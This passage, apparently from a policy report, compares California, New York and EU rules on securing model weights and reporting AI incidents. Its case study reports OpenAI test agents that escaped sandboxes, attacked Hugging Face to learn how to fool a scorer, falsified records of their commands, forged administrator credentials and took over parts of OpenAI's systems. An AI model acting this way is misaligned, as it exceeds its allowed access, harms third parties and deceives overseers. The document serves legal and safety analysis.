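| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, terrorist groups or insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
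| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

A company whose researchers keep weights on their laptops falls short of SL2. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes, since the same state may be behind both kinds of attack. SL4 is meant to defend against operations that a leading state could carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 against the few it cares about most.

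Independent layers of security guard against states, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attack in four, and eight would let through one in 256. Real layers are never fully independent, because one corrupt administrator may have access to several.

To define the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, among others. The experts estimated how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, and RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which it became necessary. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

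That disagreement seriously complicates writing SL4 into a statute. Better data will not easily resolve the disagreement, because states hide their best operations and most successful ones may never become public. RAND also says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

In 2024 RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible for the time being, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Sella Nevo, who led that study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a detailed standard for the data centres involved. These are signs that SL5 is becoming a practical engineering goal, but not evidence that any developer has reached it.

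### Three forms of legal duty

A legislature can require developers to describe their security practices, to take reasonable care, or to meet a fixed standard. California's SB 53 takes the first approach, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework requires two people to approve every use of the model weights, the developer breaks the law by letting one person approve a use alone.

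This gives developers a reason to describe their security vaguely. The Attorney General can enforce a specific promise but has almost nothing to enforce in a promise to use appropriate protections, so the company that explains its security most precisely takes on the most legal risk. California could reduce the problem by requiring more detail, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes as it begins to implement the law. But too much detail would help attackers, so SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they must to protect their cybersecurity. They have to explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

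The framework's item on weight security covers only "unreleased model weights", a phrase that SB 53 does not define. The phrase is ambiguous for models that customers use over the internet while the weights stay secret. The more natural reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, so the item covers such a model until the developer publishes them. This matches the European Chapter, under which security measures continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. But "unreleased" could instead describe the product, in which case the duty would end at launch, even though the weights would be just as valuable to a thief. This reading has some support elsewhere in SB 53, where "release date" refers to the model as a whole.

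The framework does not specifically require the ability to shut a model down. A developer might include that ability under incident response, or leave it out.

SB 1047 relied mainly on a standard of reasonable care, which would have applied however little a developer had promised. Before training a model, a developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity protections appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which are attackers with great expertise and resources, such as state hacking groups. The bill would also have forbidden a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

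A reasonable-care duty can become stricter as security improves, without new legislation. But a developer may not learn what the duty required until a court has ruled, and after a theft almost any precaution can look inadequate. Courts usually look at what other companies in the industry do, which is less helpful when only a few companies make such models and they keep their defences secret. The legislature's findings in SB 53 say that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no general duty to do so.

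The European Union combines an open-ended duty with a detailed way of meeting it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, but the Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, extends this duty to the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate.

Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security Chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A developer that signs the code sets a "Security Goal", naming the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect.

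The Chapter then lists measures that require the developer to keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt the weights to a stated strength, review access at least every six months, and run background checks on staff who could reach them. The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. If a model's risk is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria, the developer must not proceed until it has fixed the problem, and must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

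The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. Once European standards bodies have produced a formal standard, a developer who meets it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The EU may therefore move closer to a fixed standard, though none of the laws compared here imposes one outright.

| Part of secure deployment | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Act and code of practice |
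|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Follow one's own published practices for unreleased weights | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Adequate protection; the code lists measures |
| Internal use and testing | Follow one's own plan for risks from internal use | Reasonable protection from before training; safeguards before wider internal use | The code lists sandboxes and controls on insiders |
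| Misuse after release | Follow one's own plan for reducing catastrophic risk | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Reduce systemic risk; the code suggests filters and staged access |
| Withdrawal or shutdown | No specific item | Ability to shut down fully, in place before training | The code calls for restriction, withdrawal or recall as necessary |

The European rules may have a gap at the earliest stage. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a company that trained a powerful model purely for its own research might argue that Article 55 never applied to it. The code covers development before release, but only for companies that have chosen to follow it. SB 53 is clearer because it applies from the start of training and explicitly mentions internal use.

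### A thief with a state behind it

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the government warns the company that a foreign intelligence service wants the weights. The company's defences are at SL3, so they would probably stop criminals and disgruntled employees. The company would need about SL4 to stop a standard operation by the intelligence service, and SL5 if the service made this theft one of its top priorities.

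Under SB 53, a company could candidly, and apparently lawfully, publish a framework that promises protection against criminals and insiders but makes no claim about governments. If a government then stole the model, the company would have broken no security duty in SB 53 as long as it had followed the framework. But if an engineer had skipped an access check that the framework promised, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the thief got in by another route. That maximum for one violation is little more than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

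SB 1047 would not have let the company ignore the threat from state attackers. A court would have had to decide whether SL3 was reasonable protection for this model. California could have pointed to the SL4 measures RAND had already published, and the company to the experts who doubted that those measures were worth the cost. Neither side could sensibly have argued that reasonable care required SL5 when nobody could reach it. But California might have argued that a company unable to protect such a model should not train it, and the bill gave that argument some force by requiring the protections before training began.

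A developer following the European code would have to include the intelligence service in its Security Goal, because after the warning it expects an attack. The Chapter's list of measures looks roughly like SL3 with a few elements of SL4, such as special hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, so completing the list would probably not be enough to meet the goal. The developer would also have to add stronger measures or hold the model back. A company that had received no warning could more easily claim that it did not expect a state to attack.

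A statute that required SL4 would settle most of these arguments in advance. Inspectors could check the company against the list before any theft took place, and its competitors would bear similar costs. If a top-priority operation succeeded anyway, the company would still have complied with the law. On RAND's 2024 assessment, a statute requiring SL5 would in effect have banned the model. RAND also notes that a fixed list may lead a security team to concentrate on the list instead of on its own organisation's weaknesses.

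The European combination handles this case best, because a developer cannot ignore an attacker it has good reason to expect and can use the list as a starting point. But it depends heavily on regulators who can tell whether a security goal is realistic. The experts who led the drafting of the Chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit much more aggressively. They had drafted it assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. A regulator could closely examine the defences of a dozen companies, but probably not those behind hundreds of models.

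### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which changes most of what secure deployment involves. There is nothing left to steal, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. The developer also cannot monitor how people use their copies, reliably keep filters on them, or recall them if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

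The loss of monitoring affects public authorities too. Matias and Zhang argue that open weights make it hard for developers to observe incidents, and they would extend incident reporting to the other companies involved in deploying a model. In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how likely it is. It does suggest that some serious risks no longer depend on access to a closed frontier model.

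The demonstration also shows the benefits of open weights. University researchers could study the danger on their own machines, without a company having to approve the experiment or keep their accounts open. Researchers with the weights can also examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version. Defenders benefit too, since a hospital can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending confidential code to an outside company, and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

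Whether these benefits justify a release depends on the model. If it adds little to what people can already download, keeping it closed prevents little harm and deprives researchers and defenders of something useful. If it would give thousands of people a new ability to cause mass casualties, the benefits would have to be enormous, because the developer cannot take back the weights once they are published. A developer that is unsure can offer access through its own servers first and publish the weights later. The Safety and Security Chapter gives this as an example of staged access. The developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that does not depend on controlling the copies.

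Most of the legal duties therefore have to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, but sets no level of risk at which the developer must keep the weights private. SB 1047 would have gone further by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, including risk from many of the modified copies that other people might make by fine-tuning it. A developer would have had to consider those modifications before publication. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a downloaded model.

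The European code exempts a closed model from its security commitments if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights are publicly available. One company's decision to publish weights can therefore also reduce another's security duties. The rationale is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one he could download for free. That makes sense if "inferior" means inferior in every way that matters, but a model can be weaker overall and still be better at designing a pathogen. To avoid exempting such a model, the code would have to require a separate comparison for each dangerous capability.

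## How an incident-reporting duty works

The authorities may learn of a developer's security failure only if the developer tells them, so legislators impose a duty to report such incidents. Someone at the company first has to notice the incident, and the company then decides whether the law covers it. If it does, the company must send certain facts to a particular office before a deadline. Officials read the report, decide whether to act, and may eventually pass on what they learned. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so even a very short deadline has no effect on an event that nobody has to report.

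### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature listed four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
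4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Theft of the weights therefore counts only if it leads to someone's death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. If someone used the copy a year later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, the theft would become a critical safety incident, but the developer might never find out, because it cannot see what happens on the thief's machines. Loss of control, which SB 53 does not define, also counts only if it leads to death or injury. However, a single injury is enough, and it need not be serious.

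Harm from a catastrophic risk can be purely financial, because the definition of that risk includes property damage of more than $1 billion. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* is therefore slightly wrong to say that three of the four kinds of incident require injury or death. Three require some harm, but only two require injury or death. It is less clear whether a smaller harm would count if a much worse one could easily have happened. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen that injured ten people before doctors contained it, a catastrophic risk would arguably have materialised. The more natural reading, though, is that the harm itself must reach the catastrophic scale.

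Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. Deception during tests designed to elicit it is excluded, which makes sense because having to report every positive result would discourage companies from looking. The exclusion is fairly narrow, and does not apply if a model falsifies its logs during a test of its coding ability, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. The developer must still judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and two honest companies could easily disagree about that. This part of the definition does not cover a model that openly ignores its instructions, or one that deceives another company but not its own developer.

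SB 53 defines the term separately in its whistleblower provisions, where a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. The legislature evidently had this wider wording available but did not use it for the reporting duty.

### Actual harm or near misses

If the duty applies only after actual harm, such as a death, reportable incidents are easier to recognise and officials receive few reports, but they receive them late. A model that escapes from its sandbox and does no damage may have exploited the same flaw as one that later shuts down a hospital. A report of the near miss would give other developers a chance to fix the flaw first.

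New York originally chose a broader trigger. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the RAISE Act, as first signed, covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to a model's weights as an example, with no requirement that anyone be hurt. The amendments of March 2026 kept New York's short deadline but adopted a definition close to California's, which removed most of the events the deadline would have covered.

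The original wording was flawed too, because it could cover trivial events. Another of Mondaq's examples is a model that autonomously does something other than what a user requested, which, read literally, could include a coding assistant that tidies up a file without being asked. A rule like this may have to rely on developers to leave out trivial events, which also gives them an excuse to leave out embarrassing ones.

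More recent proposals try to cover near misses while still limiting what must be reported. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four triggers, three of which require no harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 after its models broke into another company's systems without triggering the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" brings in near misses, but this definition alone would leave out a model that disabled its developer's own monitoring.

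### What a broader trigger costs

An example with invented numbers shows why legislators hesitate. Suppose developers notice 10,000 unusual events a year, and 20 of these are serious enough that the state would want to know about them. Suppose also that a reviewer needs four hours to examine each report properly.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Serious events reported | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
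| Someone has already suffered harm | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| A near miss with a clear route to serious harm | 200 | 14 | 800 |
| Any unexpected behaviour that gets past a control | 4,000 | 19 | 16,000 |

Extending the duty from actual harm to near misses captures ten additional serious events and adds 195 reports, or about 20 reports per additional event. The next step captures only five more serious events and adds 760 reports for each one.

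The broadest trigger could leave officials worse informed. Two full-time reviewers have about 3,200 hours a year in total, enough to examine 800 reports. They could read every report filed under the near-miss trigger and would see all 14 serious events, but they could read only one in five reports filed under the broadest trigger. If they chose those reports at random, they would see about four serious events, no more than if developers had reported only actual harm.

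In practice, reviewers would prioritize reports rather than choose at random. If they spent 15 minutes sorting each of the 4,000 reports by urgency, they would use 1,000 hours and have time left to examine 550 properly. If the sorting caught nine in ten serious events, they would find about 17 of the 19, more than the near-miss trigger could. A broad duty can therefore work, but only if the reviewers are good at triage. Singer and colleagues include triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

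The calculation leaves out the work that reporting creates for the developer. An engineer and a lawyer may have to review every event that might qualify, and the engineer may be the person who should be fixing the problem. The totals are also useful only if companies count events in the same way. One company might record a fault that affects 50 customers as a single incident, and another as 50. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable until someone develops standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

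A short list of specific near misses is probably the best compromise. A law could require a report whenever someone steals a model's weights, a model gets out of its test environment onto an outside network, or a model disables its monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. These events should be rare enough for a small office to read every report, and identifying them takes less guesswork than interpreting a phrase like "increased risk". The list would need regular revision because it may not cover the next serious failure.

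### When the clock starts

The deadlines range from one day to more than two weeks. The European deadlines come from the code of practice's Safety and Security Chapter. The AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Rule | Deadline, with the event that starts the clock where the rule specifies one |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
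| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after the developer discovers that an incident poses the risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after the developer discovers that an incident poses the risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours |
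| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code, a death | 10 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
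| California, proposal of November 2026 | 48 hours in place of the 15 days |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not define "discovering". Discovery may come months after the incident, although a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. New York's law is more precise, starting its 72 hours no later than when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", according to the statutory wording quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The National Law Review concludes from this that a company cannot always wait for its investigation to finish.

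The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of hours allowed. Suppose an engineer notices on a Monday that some of a model's logs are missing. By Wednesday the company has good evidence that the model disabled them and hid the fact, and the following Monday it confirms this. New York's deadline falls on Saturday, five days after the engineer noticed. If "discovery" in California means confirmation, the developer has 22 days from when the engineer noticed. Under the proposed 48-hour limit it would have nine days, still four more than in New York. But if discovery means reasonable belief, the 48 hours would end on Friday, a day before New York's deadline. California should therefore define discovery if it shortens the deadline.

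The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It covers an imminent risk only if the event behind it already meets the definition of a "critical safety incident". Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and threatens to use them in an attack the next morning. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft is not a critical safety incident, and this rule does not require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, but a duty to warn of imminent danger ought to cover this case.

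A developer can also report only the incidents it notices. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it identifies incidents, but does not specify how closely the company must monitor its models. A company that monitors poorly will have less to report, so the duty partly rewards carelessness. OpenAI's proposal addresses this by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning can also give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. If they are right, a company should not rely much on a model's own account of what it did, and it needs logs that the model cannot alter.

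### Early notice or complete facts

A two-day reporting deadline lets officials warn other companies while the warning is still useful. But the reports will contain more mistakes, because the developer may not yet know how an attacker got in or whether the model was responsible. A fifteen-day deadline gives the developer time to find out, but stolen weights could reach many buyers in the meantime.

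Staged reports avoid most of this conflict. A company that follows the European code sends a first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution. California and New York let developers amend their reports, but California does not require it. A developer there could send a vague report on the fifteenth day and never add to it. If the state shortens its deadline to 48 hours without requiring a later report, it may get the disadvantages of early notice and never receive complete facts.

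California may decide soon on the 48-hour limit, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes as one of a panel's recommendations, along with reporting more kinds of incident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting". Akul Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that Newsom's administration had already drafted legislation, which Newsom wanted passed before he left office.

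### Who receives the report and what it contains

California developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a larger role, including publishing an annual summary of incidents, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Companies may be franker with an emergency office than with the official who can sue them, but the final law does not fully separate the two. It allows the Attorney General to pass incident reports on to other parts of government, which implies that the Attorney General can receive them. This raises the question of how far a state should limit the use of a developer's report against it. Protection for reporting also affects researchers.

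In New York, developers send the reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services. Urgent warnings, due within 24 hours, go instead to an authority such as the police or a public safety agency. According to the news site Infobae, a developer that has given this warning must still send DIGIT its 72-hour report. California's wording is less clear, because it makes the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. A company could perhaps argue that telling the police was enough, in which case the office responsible for AI might not be told.

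SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A company can provide that quickly, but the list does not include which model was involved, how many people were hurt, what caused the failure or what the developer has done about it. The emergency office can probably ask for more, since the law sets a minimum. The European code requires most of the missing facts in the first report and a root cause analysis by the final one.

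A company that operates in all these places may have to describe one incident to four authorities. Both California and New York can accept compliance with a suitable federal rule instead, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains in New York's case. This would reduce duplication, but California's law allows it even if the federal rule requires no report to the state, so California's emergency office could approve a rule that leaves it without any reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely. That seems a better solution, because it reduces the gaps between states without making any of them depend on the federal government.

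### Confidential or public reports

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. The legislature reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that New York also exempts its reports.

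There is a strong case for keeping an incident report confidential for the first few days, because it may describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed and that also exists in competitors' systems. Companies will probably also write less if they expect customers and plaintiffs' lawyers to read their reports. But if reports stay secret permanently, people harmed by an incident may never learn what caused it, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted on a warning.

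Delaying publication would preserve most of the benefits of confidentiality. A state could keep the full report secret and publish a technical summary once the developer had fixed the flaw, or after a set period if it had not. Officials would have to remove details that were still dangerous, such as a method for getting past a safeguard that other companies use.

### What happens after the report

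SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer, but sets no deadline and does not require the office to investigate, reply to the developer or warn other companies. The office may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include other developers, who may most need the information.

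The law's main provision for sharing lessons is an annual report to the legislature and the governor, beginning on 1 January 2027, with anonymised and combined information about incidents. This is slow, since a flaw reported in February might not appear until the following January. The report may also not be very informative. With only a handful of large developers and perhaps one or two incidents a year, officials would have to leave out much to conceal which company was involved, including the technical details that would help another company avoid the same failure.

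The November recommendations would require more if the state ordered a developer to shut down a model. The emergency office would then have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It would make sense to do the same after any serious incident. A company that promptly shuts down its own model may have as much to teach others as one that was ordered to, and its report is likely to be more candid.

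### Reports from the public and other companies

People outside the developer may be best placed to notice an incident. A company can detect an attack on its servers before the developer knows that its model is responsible, and a cloud provider may notice unusual traffic. When a model's weights are public, the developer may see nothing. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Outside reports partly remedy this, because a developer has less to gain from silence if somebody else may tell the state.

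Both states accept reports from the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* directs members of the public to the same confidential portal that developers use. Under SB 53, they also have to fill in the same form. They must explain why an event meets the legal definition and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, which outsiders will rarely know. The portal should let people leave the internal-use answer blank and send whatever evidence they have.

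One objection is that public reports add noise. Many people have received bad advice from a chatbot, and few know how narrowly the law defines an incident. Some will mistake a strange answer for an escape attempt, and others may report out of a grudge against the company. If 5,000 members of the public sent in reports and one in 500 described a serious event, officials would have to find those ten among 4,990 others. SB 53 deals with this by letting the emergency office choose whether to review public reports, but the office could then lawfully ignore a report from a hospital that had kept detailed records of an attack.

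Officials would do better to sort public reports by the evidence that comes with them. An affected company that sends server logs deserves a prompt reply from a person. An anonymous complaint with no details can wait, although several similar complaints about one model in a week should move them up the queue. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Those standards would help officials judge a report from a developer's competitor. The state would need more staff to do this well, but if only developers reported incidents, it would depend on the company with the most to lose from the report.

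## Testing the reporting rules against the AI agent breaches of 2026

California's reporting duty had been in force for six months when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The break-in is a good case for examining the reporting rules because OpenAI and a group of outside researchers later published long accounts of it. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it to them.

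### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had put the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's live systems, took some of the company's credentials and copied four private collections of source code.

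METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

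METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. News reports mostly describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce them. The agents acted on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

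OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised responders that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had reached the internet again by the next day.

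The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although one of the company's teams had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as a failure both to spot warnings and to act on them.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over parts of the company's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI then learned that it was also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging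 Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the following day.

Much is still unclear. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and agreed in advance to answer seven questions about how the agents behaved. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's response, so METR did not examine why staff let the test continue in June. It also did not study how training produced the behaviour.

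Even on the questions it could ask, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but says it might have missed some.

### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

In the month of the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through the legal definition of a critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out.

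The agents took credentials, data and code, but nobody was injured. The breaches therefore don't fit the first kind of incident, which is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

The breaches come a little closer to qualifying as harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the statute's list of dangerous conduct, but the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold.

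The third kind is loss of control, which in California again counts only if it causes a death or an injury. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of agents that escaped twice and attacked a stranger.

The remaining type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is much harder to decide because the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

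METR's findings in August partly answered that question. The agents did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own work, and they succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, usually by making it look as if they had run a different command. But these were small experiments that a reader could easily spot, and they were meant to deceive the scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

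OpenAI could argue from this that the agents never deceived their developer. But the scorer was part of OpenAI's test, so an attempt to fool it was an attempt to fool OpenAI. The agents also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's server accepted as genuine, and most people would call that deceptive if a human hacker did it.

SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking. The exclusion limits only the deception category, so it is narrower than the San Francisco news site Mission Local suggests when it describes SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

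Arnold and Llerena thought that increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to prove, since the breach did limited financial damage and a catastrophe would have to be vastly worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation, and a "critical shift in the security landscape". That description will make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the risk of autonomous cyberattacks has not materially increased, although it could still argue that the deception was too crude to demonstrate the increase.

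Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported in September. His conclusion is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the evidence about forged credentials and falsified records. If the incident did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the 15-day reporting deadline expired on 4 August, also before that evidence was published.

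This is a flaw in the definition more than in how anyone reads it. The duty to report begins only once a developer knows whether an incident involved deception and what it implies about catastrophic risk, which an investigation is supposed to find out. Arnold and Llerena would treat loss of control or deception as sufficient but not necessary for a report, and would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

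An earlier draft of SB 53 might have led to a different result. Legislators amended the bill so that certain kinds of incident counted only if they "actually result in harm", according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress partly on his record on AI, and nobody can test his claim, but SB 1047 did have more grounds for requiring a report.

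### Europe, New York and a rule for near misses

OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code of practice, OpenAI had five days from learning of its models' involvement to report it, until 25 July. European officials therefore received a notice that California's officials thought their own law did not require. However, the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

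New York's law was not yet in force, but its 72-hour deadline would have made little difference because the law covers the same four kinds of incident, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended Act. The legislature's stated purpose fits this case much better than its definition does. In the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, legislators find that timely reports let the government monitor "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Hundreds of agents organising a cyberattack is a fairly clear example of that.

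If the deception argument succeeds, New York's law has two advantages over California's. A reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to start New York's reporting deadline, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report before the evidence was complete, instead of waiting for METR. New York's Department of Financial Services also has a broad power to write regulations, which California did not give its emergency office. The department could, for example, tell developers that forging a credential counts as a deceptive technique.

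New York's original bill would probably have covered the breach and the warnings before it, because an increased risk of critical harm was enough to require a report, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains. A third possibility is to require reports of the near misses on the short list proposed above: stolen weights, escape onto an outside network and disabled monitoring.

The table applies all three definitions to what OpenAI's staff knew on three dates. It assumes that a near-miss rule would also allow 72 hours.

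| What staff knew | Definition now shared by California and New York | New York's original definition | Short list of near misses |
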